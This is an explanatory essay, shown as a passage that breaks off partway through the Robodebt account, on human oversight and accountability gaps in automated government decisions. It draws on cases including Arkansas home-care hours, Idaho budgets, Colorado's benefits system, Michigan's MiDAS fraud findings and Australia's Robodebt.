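# Human oversight of automated public-sector decisions: who checks the coding and classification, and how accountability gaps arise

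## How an official decision is automated, and where people check it

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make official decisions about individual people, such as whether someone gets a benefit, how many hours of home care the state pays for, or whether an inspector opens a file. The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers were deciding 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications by 2014, and about 90% of the 11 million income-tax returns a year. Public bodies that work this way usually say that a person remains responsible. What that person can do about a wrong decision depends heavily on the stage at which they are involved, and much of the process is over before anyone looks at a case.

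An automated decision is an official decision that software produces wholly or largely, whether by fixed rules or by a statistical model. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, list six ways to divide the work between software and officials. Software can lay out options for an official, recommend one outcome, carry out an outcome unless an official stops it, hand the case to an official, replace the official's decision with a different one, or do everything alone. They avoid the word "solely", which European data-protection law uses, because it would exclude decisions that include a token human step.

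### One claim, from statute to appeal

Maria, an invented claimant, is a cleaner who rents a flat with a friend. Her country's parliament has created a housing supplement of 300 a month. Under the Act, a tenant qualifies if her "regular income" is below 1,200 a month or, for a couple, if their combined income is below 1,800. Maria earned 1,900 in the month she applied and 700 in each of the two months before. Her friend earns 1,500.

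Legislators and the policy officials who draft for them act first. They have left "regular income" and "couple" undefined, perhaps carelessly, or perhaps so that officials could use judgment in unusual cases. This does little harm when a caseworker interprets the Act with Maria present and a superior or a court can correct the interpretation. But a program must have definitions of both terms built in before Maria applies.

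That answer comes from rule translation, the turning of law or policy into program code. A policy official writes a specification and a programmer codes it, often at a vendor (a private firm that builds or runs a decision system for a public body). If they define income as the average of the last three months, Maria's is 1,100 and she qualifies, but if they use the latest month, it is 1,900 and she doesn't. Both readings are defensible, and the team's choice will apply to every tenant with uneven pay. Legislators voted on the wording of the law and never see this choice. Testers who compare the program with its specification won't find it either, because the specification already contains it. A lawyer who could read code might notice it. In *Rules, Computation and Politics*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani looked for such choices in French housing benefit. They had no access to the official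 program, so they rebuilt the calculation themselves and met the ministry officials who write the housing law. They identified three types of "micro-choices" that had gone unnoticed.

Someone also has to update the code whenever the law changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a case in Australia where nobody did. The framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other duties. Until April 2022, the statute required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of a persistent offender who had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials also had to consider whether the penalty was right for the particular person. The software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official had rejected the excuse and recorded the failure. This happened to 964 people before the employment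 department, DEWR, paused these cancellations in July 2024, and to another 45 after the pause.

An official had looked at each of the 964 cases but had considered only the person's excuse, although the decision no longer depended on that alone. DEWR said its policy staff had thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers had thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Quality checks at DEWR and at Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, missed the error.

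Maria's claim now reaches data coding, the step at which someone turns facts about a person into the fields, codes and labels that software reads. For the other adult in the home, the form offers "partner", "relative" and "lodger". A data-entry clerk, working from Maria's phone call, picks "partner". The clerk may never learn how the field is used later. Often there is no clerk, because the agency copies the entry from another public body. Zouridis and colleagues found that Dutch agencies reused each other's data even where the definitions only roughly matched, mostly without checking the substance, and relied on citizens to report mistakes. In the systems they studied, staff who attached a two-digit code to someone and later withdrew it could not delete it, but could only add a note that it was wrong. Maria is therefore the person best placed to notice a wrong code, provided she sees it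 and knows it matters.

The next step is classification, which places a person or case in a category, such as a risk group or funding level, that determines how they are treated. With every line of code working as its author intended, the program puts Maria among the couples and adds 1,100 to 1,500. Because the total of 2,600 is above the limit of 1,800, it returns a refusal.

This is a fixed-rule system, in which people write the conditions and weights themselves. For a statistical model, developers run a procedure that derives the weights from records of past cases, and the model produces a score or a probability. A wrong fixed rule affects everyone who shares the relevant fact in the same way, so a single well-chosen test case can expose it. A statistical model will misclassify some people even when the data and code are in order, because the traits it relies on only tend to go together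 with the outcome. Suppose Maria's agency also scores claims for fraud, and 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. If the model flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, investigators receive 575 files, 495 of which concern people who did nothing wrong.

It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of system is in use. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, mention that earlier researchers took it for artificial intelligence. It was a 24-item questionnaire with points for the answers, a formula and fixed cut-offs. Officials tried out versions of the formula on pilot data until the groups came close to 20, 60 and 20% of the unemployed, rather than deriving the cut-offs from what jobseekers needed. They later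 quietly changed the target to 15, 70 and 15%. The ministry estimated that this adjustment would affect how the software classified more than a tenth of the unemployed, hundreds of thousands of people, even though their circumstances had not changed.

Human review means that a person examines a software output before or after it takes effect. A caseworker opens Maria's file and sees "couple, income above limit, refuse". Replacing that result with a different one is called an override, and the override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. Whether she overrides the result depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and partly on her position. Meaningful human involvement means review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*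 (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives a similar list, taken from work by Sterz and colleagues. It adds that reviewers need "fitting intentions", meaning that they have to want to protect the people affected, which is difficult in an office that rewards speed. Maria's caseworker has the authority to override, but nothing on her screen shows that "partner" was a clerk's nearest guess.

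If the agency's notice says only "income above the limit", Maria will probably think of the month her income was 1,900 and conclude that the agency is right. Smith (2025) argues more generally in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that an explanation of one refusal may not reveal faulty data or a vendor's influence. If Maria does appeal, a tribunal can look at the flat, the friend and the meaning of "couple", and correct her case. Other tenants with the same code stay refused unless the agency looks for them. To do that, it needs an audit trail, a record of which data, rules and people produced each decision. The tribunal depends on such records too. Talbert (2026) observes in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that the software officials in American federal agencies must use to work through a case also shapes the record that judges later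 review.

### Discretion moves to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives the standard account of how automation affects officials. It starts from Michael Lipsky's "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with citizens and have real discretion, or room to choose within the rules. Dutch student-grant officers once had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

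Computers entered the student grants office in the mid-1960s, and to automate each step, the office had to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s officers still formally assessed applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new Act in 1986, form processors typed in what students had written, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. Speeding fines were similarly automated from 1990, with cameras recording offences and a central agency collecting the fines. Once applicants enter their own data and agencies link their computers, form processors are no longer needed either. The result is a system-level bureaucracy, staffed by designers, managers, help-desk workers and some lawyers who handle objections.

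On this account, discretion now lies with system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. They decide which definitions to use and what vague terms mean, and their choices apply to everyone. An administrative court rejected one such choice, the coded version of the students' travel-expense rules. Bovens and Zouridis regard this work as close to legislation. They want parliaments to examine it, agencies to publish their decision trees, and hardship clauses for people whose circumstances don't fit any branch of the tree.

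They don't regret that software has replaced officials who could look out of the window to see who came by car. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. Most errors in that research arose where the system gave only partial support and civil servants relied on it too much. This finding counts against the view that having a person at the screen is always safer than having none. They limit their account to large "decision-making factories" that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework, and it fits best where the law already has an if/then form. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

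It is less settled who receives the discretion. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained the Polish formula, which the ministry had kept secret until a watchdog group won it in court, and compared it with the statute and regulation behind it. The regulation referred to an unemployed person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire allowed only one main reason from a fixed list. Willingness to "undertake work without a contract" counted in a jobseeker's favour, although Polish labour law requires a written contract. From internal papers and interviews, they concluded that ministry and employment-service officials, rather than programmers or statisticians, had exercised much of this discretion and had made most of their choices before the law was passed. This corrects Bovens and Zouridis on who the designers are but is consistent with their larger point, since in Poland too, people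 who would never meet the jobseekers made the decisive choices out of public view.

### Answerable without understanding

A manager is responsible for a decision because of the office she holds. The Australian statute allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law, and those decisions then count as the head's own. Zouridis and colleagues describe a similar position in the Netherlands, where ministers and top managers keep their formal powers and must still approve any new application or data link. Their day-to-day control, however, is over the number of cases processed. In the child-benefit and tax systems, even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the surrounding process, because staff had been adding to the programs for years.

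It makes sense to hold managers answerable even when they don't understand the system, because if ignorance were a defence, they would have good reason to stay ignorant. But the rule protects Maria only if it pushes the manager to find someone who understands the system and will look for errors.

Where that fails, the result is an accountability gap, in which a decision causes harm and nobody who could have prevented it has to answer for it. The clerk who coded Maria chose from the options on the form. The vendor's designer could have added a fourth option but has no obligation to her. The manager must answer for the refusal but has only seen a count of claims processed. Smith calls this a problem of "many hands", in which decisions are spread across public and private organisations, leaving no meaningful target for accountability. The EDPS warns of a related outcome, in which the blame falls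 on whichever reviewer was operating the system.

The Australian cancellations are arguably only partly a case of an accountability gap, because the department's head was answerable and could have ordered a check of the software when the Act changed. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* set out plans to remove automated steps during 2026 where the law requires it.

### Three roles for a person

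Agencies that promise human oversight may mean any of three quite different jobs.

A person may approve each case before the decision takes effect. This is the only arrangement in which someone has to open Maria's file, but it is expensive, so agencies tend to limit the time spent on each case. It is also the role most exposed to automation bias. Polish caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the software's classifications, but that figure alone can't show whether they agreed, had no time or were afraid to object. Some of them adjusted the answers they typed in to get the group they wanted, and an override rate doesn't capture those changes. A seeded-error test gives better evidence. A supervisor places cases known to be wrong in the reviewer's queue and measures how many the reviewer catches. The EDPS describes a similar practice in airport security, where fictional threats are projected into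 X-ray images of luggage.

Monitoring for exceptions is cheaper. The software decides the ordinary cases, and a person handles those it sets aside or steps in when something looks wrong. Dutch tax officials, for example, handle the roughly one return in ten that fraud-risk rules pick out. The weakness is that the software directs the person's attention. Its designer has to foresee which kinds of case need a person, and the EDPS cautions against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual situations if nobody has built in a way for it to do so. Maria's file shows two adults at one address with an income above the limit, which is not unusual.

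Someone may instead review aggregate results, either totals or a sample of finished decisions. This reviewer might notice that tenants coded as couples win their appeals unusually often, a pattern that a caseworker looking at a single file could not see. But by then the refusals have already taken effect, and people whose cases fall outside the sample get no help unless the agency acts on the pattern. Totals can also be misleading. A reviewer who compared the first Polish results with the ministry's target of 20, 60 and 20% might have found little to report, because officials had adjusted the formula to produce that split.

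## Arkansas: coding errors in the formula for home-care hours

Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, allows states to pay for care at home for people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Arkansas's scheme is called ARChoices. Its attendants help disabled and elderly people wash, dress, eat and use the toilet. For about seventeen years, a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) assessed each person and decided how many hours of help they needed, up to 56 a week. In January 2016 DHS began using a formula to set the hours. A nurse still asked the questions, but software calculated the hours from the answers.

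Seven people whose hours had fallen sued the following year. The Arkansas Supreme Court's ruling on DHS's first appeal, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), describes how the formula worked and how it affected them.

### From answers to hours

The nurse works through 286 questions. For everyday activities such as turning over in bed or getting onto the toilet, she generally gives a score from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence), according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide that the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote for clients in 2017. Other questions cover diagnoses, treatments and recent symptoms. Software uses the answers to put the person in one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), each with a fixed number of weekly hours, from 6 to 81. As the Ledgerwood opinion notes, the nurse cannot move a person to another group to account for their particular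 needs. Australia has since adopted the same restriction for aged care.

Three organisations had shaped the result before the nurse arrived. InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition, supplied the groups, and its president, Brant Fries, wrote the algorithm. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, quote his testimony that statistical software had searched thousands of possibilities for the divisions that best explained why one person's care cost more than another's. The finished algorithm was 17 pages of code, and a vendor then had to rewrite Fries's logic in its own software. DHS chose the hours for each group and, according to Legal Aid, admitted in court documents that it had lost the data on which it based them. By September 2016, nobody had qualified for the top figure of 81 hours.

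Because hours are assigned by group, a single answer can change a person's care a great deal or not at all. If a man's answers put him in a group worth 20 hours, close to the boundary of a group worth 30, most of them could change without affecting his care, but one that moved him across the boundary would give him ten more hours. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the Arkansas cases, said in a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database that one point for a fever in the last three days, or for open pressure sores, could make a huge difference. A recent fever is a poor guide to how much help someone will need in six months, yet the nurse normally came only once a year.

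Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with all life activities, went from 56 hours of home care a week to 32. Peggy Sanders, who has heart failure and kidney disease, went from 48 to 21. Louella Jones lost 21 of her 40 hours and testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare it, and had been left in soiled clothing. The seven plaintiffs lost 43% of their hours on average.

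They were not typical of everyone in the programme. DHS's figures for May 2016, which the plaintiffs' own lawyers cited, showed cuts for 47% of people and increases for 43%. The lawyers argued that the most severely disabled people had lost the most, citing the fact that most of the hundred or so people who had come to them had previously received at least 40 hours. That is suggestive, but people whose hours went up had no reason to call a lawyer. DHS could have settled the question by publishing the size of the cuts and increases, but Legal Aid says it never did.

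### Who found the errors

De Liban found many of the problems by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had sought his help. The formula gave one amputee less care because he was classed as having "no foot problems", although he was missing a foot. It allocated a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as a person with quadriplegia alone. It also ignored people's history of falls, although frequent falls mean a person needs more watching.

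Another error came out in October 2016, during the federal trial of a lawsuit brought for Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman from West Helena. De Liban asked Fries on the witness stand to work through her case by hand. His result differed from the DHS software's, and the state's lawyer conceded a mistake. Fries said there were probably others but, according to Calo and Citron, offered no systematic way to find them.

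Advocates also discovered during the litigation that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that the error cut hundreds of people's hours. Legal Aid's guide lists both conditions among the diagnoses that affect which group a person is placed in, so Fries's design probably included them and the vendor's version mishandled them.

If so, DHS could easily have caught the error before anyone lost care by running a few hundred old assessments through both versions and comparing the results. The same test would not have caught the problem with the amputee, because both versions would presumably have counted him as having no foot problems. To catch that, someone who knew the patients had to review the results and have the power to object.

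The nurses knew the patients, but they didn't know how the formula worked and couldn't change what it produced. Craig Cloud, who ran the responsible division, had far more authority. But according to Legal Aid, he and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody at DHS who could explain it. Nobody at DHS therefore had all the knowledge and authority needed for meaningful human involvement.

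A hearing officer could restore someone's hours on appeal. But to keep their existing hours during the appeal, people had to file within ten days of getting the notice, and if they lost, they owed DHS for the extra care. They also had to challenge an hours figure that the people who issued it couldn't explain. In Ledgerwood, the trial judge decided that the plaintiffs could sue without appealing first because an appeal would be futile, and the Arkansas Supreme Court agreed.

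### What the Arkansas courts decided

Neither court ruled against the formula on the ground that it misjudged people's needs. Calo and Citron write that the federal judge permanently barred DHS from automating home-care decisions until it could explain them, but the written judgment in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016) is narrower. Jacobs won her claims about notice, and the judge granted an injunction to give her complete relief on them. DHS won on the claim that it lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules that people can find out. The judge dismissed her claims about hearings but left her free to bring them again. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that he later awarded Legal Aid half of the $151,560 it had requested in legal fees, partly because some of its claims had failed.

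DHS kept using the formula, and the seven plaintiffs sued in state court in January 2017 over how it had adopted the rule. Arkansas law requires an agency to publish notice of a new rule and invite comments. DHS had put the formula in a 242-page packet, but in the notice at the front it mentioned only the merger of two programmes and a pay rise for personal care, from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter-hour. In December 2015 Cloud wrote to the people in the programme, telling them they would "continue to receive the same services". When DHS asked a legislative subcommittee for approval that month, it did not mention that it would assess people differently.

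Judge Wendell Griffen stopped DHS from reassessing the seven in February 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld his order that November. In May 2018 he barred DHS from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. This was a victory for the people in the programme, but DHS could still bring back the same formula with a better notice.

### Idaho's data and Colorado's rules

A federal judge in Idaho had already gone further in a case about care budgets. Idaho gives each adult in its developmental disabilities programme an annual budget, calculated by applying weights to facts about the person and adding a constant. In July 2011 it changed the weights, the variables and the constant. Many people's budgets fell, and the Ninth Circuit (2015) recorded that their notices gave the new amount but no reason for the reduction. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for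 an explanation, the state replied that the formula was a trade secret. The ACLU's lawyers then questioned the employees who had worked on it, and each said somebody else was responsible.

Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled on the case, K.W. v. Armstrong, in March 2016. According to Calo and Citron, he found that more than 18% of the records Idaho had used to build the formula contained "incomplete or unbelievable information". He also found that the agency had known that up to 15% of people would not get enough money and that the formula needed recalculating, but it neither recalculated the formula nor checked how many people actually got too little. Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, violating their constitutional right to due process.

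Any formula will be wrong for some people, and a state could defend using one despite the 15% if those people could get their budgets corrected. That is why Winmill wanted regular testing and a "robust appeals process". But someone whose notice gives only a total can't tell whether they are among the 15%. A hearing officer looking at a single file would not see the fault either, because the fault was in other people's records and had affected everyone's weights.

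In Colorado, the problem was in the rules coded into CBMS, the benefits system the state bought in 2004. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argued that programmers routinely alter policy when they translate it into code, and cited Colorado among her examples. The system contained more than 900 rules that had not gone through public notice and comment. It cut off Medicaid for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. It denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, in violation of Colorado law. It also made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were "beggars", which no law required.

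These are rule-translation errors, in which a program departs from the text it is meant to carry out. The vendor's handling of diabetes in Arkansas seems to be one too, although the software there departed from another program rather than a statute. The choice about Maria's "regular income" was different, because the law was vague and someone had to pick a meaning. The law on drug convictions was clear, and a lawyer who compared the rule with the statute could have found the mistake before the system launched. Citron doubted that appeals would catch many of these errors, because hearing officers are prone to automation bias too.

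The comparison may become harder to make. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, quotes a state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If the claim is accurate, there may be no programmer's version of the rules for a lawyer to read.

### The argument from consistency

DHS had a serious reason for wanting a formula, because two people with the same needs can get different amounts of care when each nurse uses her own judgment. DHS administrators said that a computer would be cheaper and wouldn't favour some people as a nurse might. Cloud told a local television station that the algorithm "uses objective standards" and gave "consistent decisions". For years, nurses may have given too few hours to some of the 43% whose hours rose.

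The Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) was also under federal pressure. According to its *Court Ordered Information* page, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. When Griffen's ruling raised the prospect of a return to nurses' judgment, an official wrote that CMS "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*.

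The best test would be to send two nurses separately to the same patients under each system and compare how far the hours differed. Neither the Jacobs judgment nor the Ledgerwood opinion cites such a study, so it remains unproven that the formula gave more consistent hours for the same patient. There is reason to doubt that it did, because a nurse still had to decide whether a patient needed "limited assistance", which scores 3, or "extensive assistance", which scores 4. Legal Aid warned its clients that nurses sometimes rushed or recorded answers wrongly. Two nurses who disagreed by one point might produce the same hours or very different ones, depending on how close the patient was to a boundary.

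With the formula, the same answers always gave the same hours when run through the same software. But Fries and DHS's software reached different results for the same client, so even this consistency depended on the vendor having copied the logic correctly. A nurse who underestimates the effects of diabetes harms only her own patients, and a colleague who takes over her round may notice. A similar mistake in the vendor's code affected hundreds of people across the state, and there were no decisions by other nurses to reveal it.

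I think DHS's argument justifies using a formula as a starting point, but not forbidding nurses to depart from it. DHS could have let a nurse change the hours if she wrote down her reasons, and compared the overrides to see which nurses were generous and which of the formula's groups were badly set. CMS might have refused this too. But when the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned a contempt order against DHS in 2019, Chief Justice Kemp pointed out in dissent that DHS had not indicated it ever asked CMS about another method, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

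### What replaced the formulas

DHS at first tried to keep the formula, obtaining legislators' approval for an emergency rule within days of Griffen's May 2018 ruling. This led to the contempt order. A legislative panel later backed a regular version of the rule, but without enthusiasm. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* quotes one legislator as telling the people who had come to object, "[Resource utilization groups] is not the system we want".

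By January 2019 DHS was using another questionnaire and algorithm, the Arkansas Independent Assessment, to decide whether people qualified for the programme at all. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, describes the assessment as technically simpler but says that it found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care. Ginger Elder had received attendant care since 2015. DHS assessed her in January 2019 and ended her care on 25 March, the day it received her appeal. In June 2020 she got a new care plan with about 30 hours a week.

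Elder and others sued because DHS had cut off their care before hearing their appeals. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care cuts* (2023) reports that DHS agreed in 2023 to pay that amount to settle a suit by three disabled people who made this complaint. DHS has also proposed a rule that would continue care automatically during an appeal unless the person opts out. The rule would protect people while they wait for a human review, but it would not make the first decision more accurate.

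Idaho has taken longer. Winmill gave the state 90 days to propose plans for fixing the formula and the appeals. The state then agreed in a settlement to provide clearer notices, a written standard for getting a higher budget, and copies of the scoring book that the assessor fills out, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. In 2024, eight years after the ruling, the court appointed a special master to speed things up, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page.

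Colorado kept CBMS. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) was still tracing errors to the state's computer systems, including outdated financial information and wrong reply deadlines. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes county workers who might go through 80 screens for one moderately complex application, copying data by hand from one screen to another.

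## Michigan and Robodebt: fraud findings and debts issued without a human check

Michigan and Australia used software to review benefits they had already paid, unlike Arkansas, Idaho and Colorado, where software miscalculated or refused help that people were asking for. They accused people of fraud or billed them for money that many didn't owe. Both compared what claimants had reported for each week or fortnight with what employers had reported for a much longer period, and both let the software finish the case if the claimant didn't reply. Each also had a version in which staff handled the file, but many of the same mistakes occurred there.

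### A year's pay divided by 26

Much of the harm came from income averaging, in which an agency spreads someone's pay for a long period evenly over the weeks or fortnights in that period.

Suppose an Australian named Daniel earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses his job. For the other 13 fortnights he lives on benefits and truthfully reports no income. His employer tells the tax office that it paid him A$26,000 that year. Dividing this by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which he earned nothing, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000.

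Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce Daniel's benefit by A$400. Over 13 fortnights, the calculated debt is A$5,200, and a 10% penalty of the kind Australia charged raises it to A$5,720, even though he owes nothing.

The mistake doesn't cancel out over the year because, although averaging also understates what Daniel earned while he was working, he wasn't claiming then, so there is no benefit to recalculate. The method works for someone who earns the same part-time wage all year, but it fails for people who move in and out of work, and unemployment benefits exist largely for them.

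### How MiDAS found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which averaged income over three months. The state contracted out the design and hoped for better service and more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017).

Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported their earnings for each week. If a quarter's wages, spread over its weeks, implied that someone had worked in a week for which they had claimed, MiDAS flagged the claim and sent a questionnaire. In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the account of claimants who had sued over the system. They said that the questionnaire went to the person's online account with the agency, which many had stopped checking when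 their benefits ended, and that MiDAS issued a finding of fraud if the person didn't reply within ten days.

The evidence MiDAS used didn't support its findings of overpayment or fraud. A quarterly wage total doesn't show that a person worked in a particular week. Even when someone had worked and been overpaid, it doesn't show that they lied. Fraud requires intent, which wage records don't establish, and people fail to answer questionnaires for many reasons.

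Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained, described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, also point to a major problem importing data into the $47 million system. As a result, the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Deadline Detroit reports that the state penalised some people at a rate of 400% and withdrew the money automatically from their bank accounts.

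### What the state found when it looked again

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined those it had made since October 2013. It published the final results, which cover only people who had not appealed, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
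|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

That is about 44,000 reversals. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports refunds of $20.8 million. Appeals had settled another 4,955 cases, fewer than one in thirteen of the total.

News reports usually give the error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state had looked at 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The 93% figure is accurate for those cases, but the complete review gives a better estimate of the system's error rate.

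A person could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. They might fairly have had to repay the benefits, but not to pay a fraud penalty as well.

Investigators may have cut the error rate by half, but the cases that reached them were not a random sample and could have been stronger or weaker than the rest to begin with. Either way, 44% of the fraud findings they handled were wrong, so their involvement was not much of a safeguard.

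The agency's interim figures help explain why the investigators did so badly. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had by then reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter. These made up about a third of all the cases reviewed. Another 15% were reversed after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 5% there had been no overpayment, which the agency could have checked before alleging fraud.

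The federal Department of Labor eventually disallowed the averaging. The state agency then reversed such cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to provide. Some of the people it cleared may have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency had no basis for accusing them of fraud if it couldn't show that they had worked in a given week.

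### Auditors, vendors and settlements

Michigan's Auditor General had already examined the system in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The backlog had begun to grow before MiDAS launched, so the software can't account for all of it. Judges upheld the agency in only 21% of appeals that didn't involve fraud.

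The agency did even worse in fraud appeals, winning 8%, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Open Minds calls this a 92% error rate for MiDAS, but that figure covers only people who appealed, and they probably had better cases than those who didn't.

A second audit, in April 2016, helps explain why so few people appealed. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the agency had not properly told people why it was accusing them. Open Minds adds that people who received inadequate notices in 2014 could not appeal in time.

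The vendors' share of the blame is harder to settle. Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as designed to find fraud and operate without human oversight. A vendor can build such a system, but only the agency could decide to act on its findings without reviewing them. In the Cahoo case, claimants sued state officials and technology companies, including SAS, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions.

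The agency settled a separate federal suit in 2017 and agreed to make permanent the changes that followed the end of automatic findings (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency. The state had kept using MiDAS in the meantime, and later chose Deloitte to replace the system under a $78 million contract.

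### Australia removes the compliance officer

The Australian government scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and sought to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated the scheme. Royal commissions are Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints Holmes's overview.

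The Department of Human Services, the forerunner of Services Australia, had compared benefit and tax records for years. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay details. The department decided whether there was a debt only after these checks.

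In late 2014 Human Services employees proposed a far larger exercise, covering 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. The software would ask recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't respond, couldn't explain it, or agreed with the employer's total, the software would average that total over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and calculate a debt. The designers wanted as little staff involvement as possible because the predicted savings depended on it. They left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

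Without the compliance officer, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. Many needed payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer used. Other recipients logged in and confirmed the employer's figure because it was correct for the year, but the department did not warn them that it would then average that figure. By 27 January 2017 Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

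The department could have predicted this from its own 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact. That year it also ran a manual version, which Services Australia lists as one form of the scheme. Staff handled these cases, but they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. Human involvement did not help Daniel if staff were instructed to treat a lack of reply as proof of a debt.

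### Who knew about the legal problem

Officials knew that averaging was legally doubtful before Cabinet considered the scheme. Under Australia's Social Security Act, entitlement depends on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. Policy staff there also warned that it could produce wrong debts.

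In February 2015, Human Services passed the warning on to ministers, telling them that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that the departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes. Less than two weeks later, a draft of the Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March.

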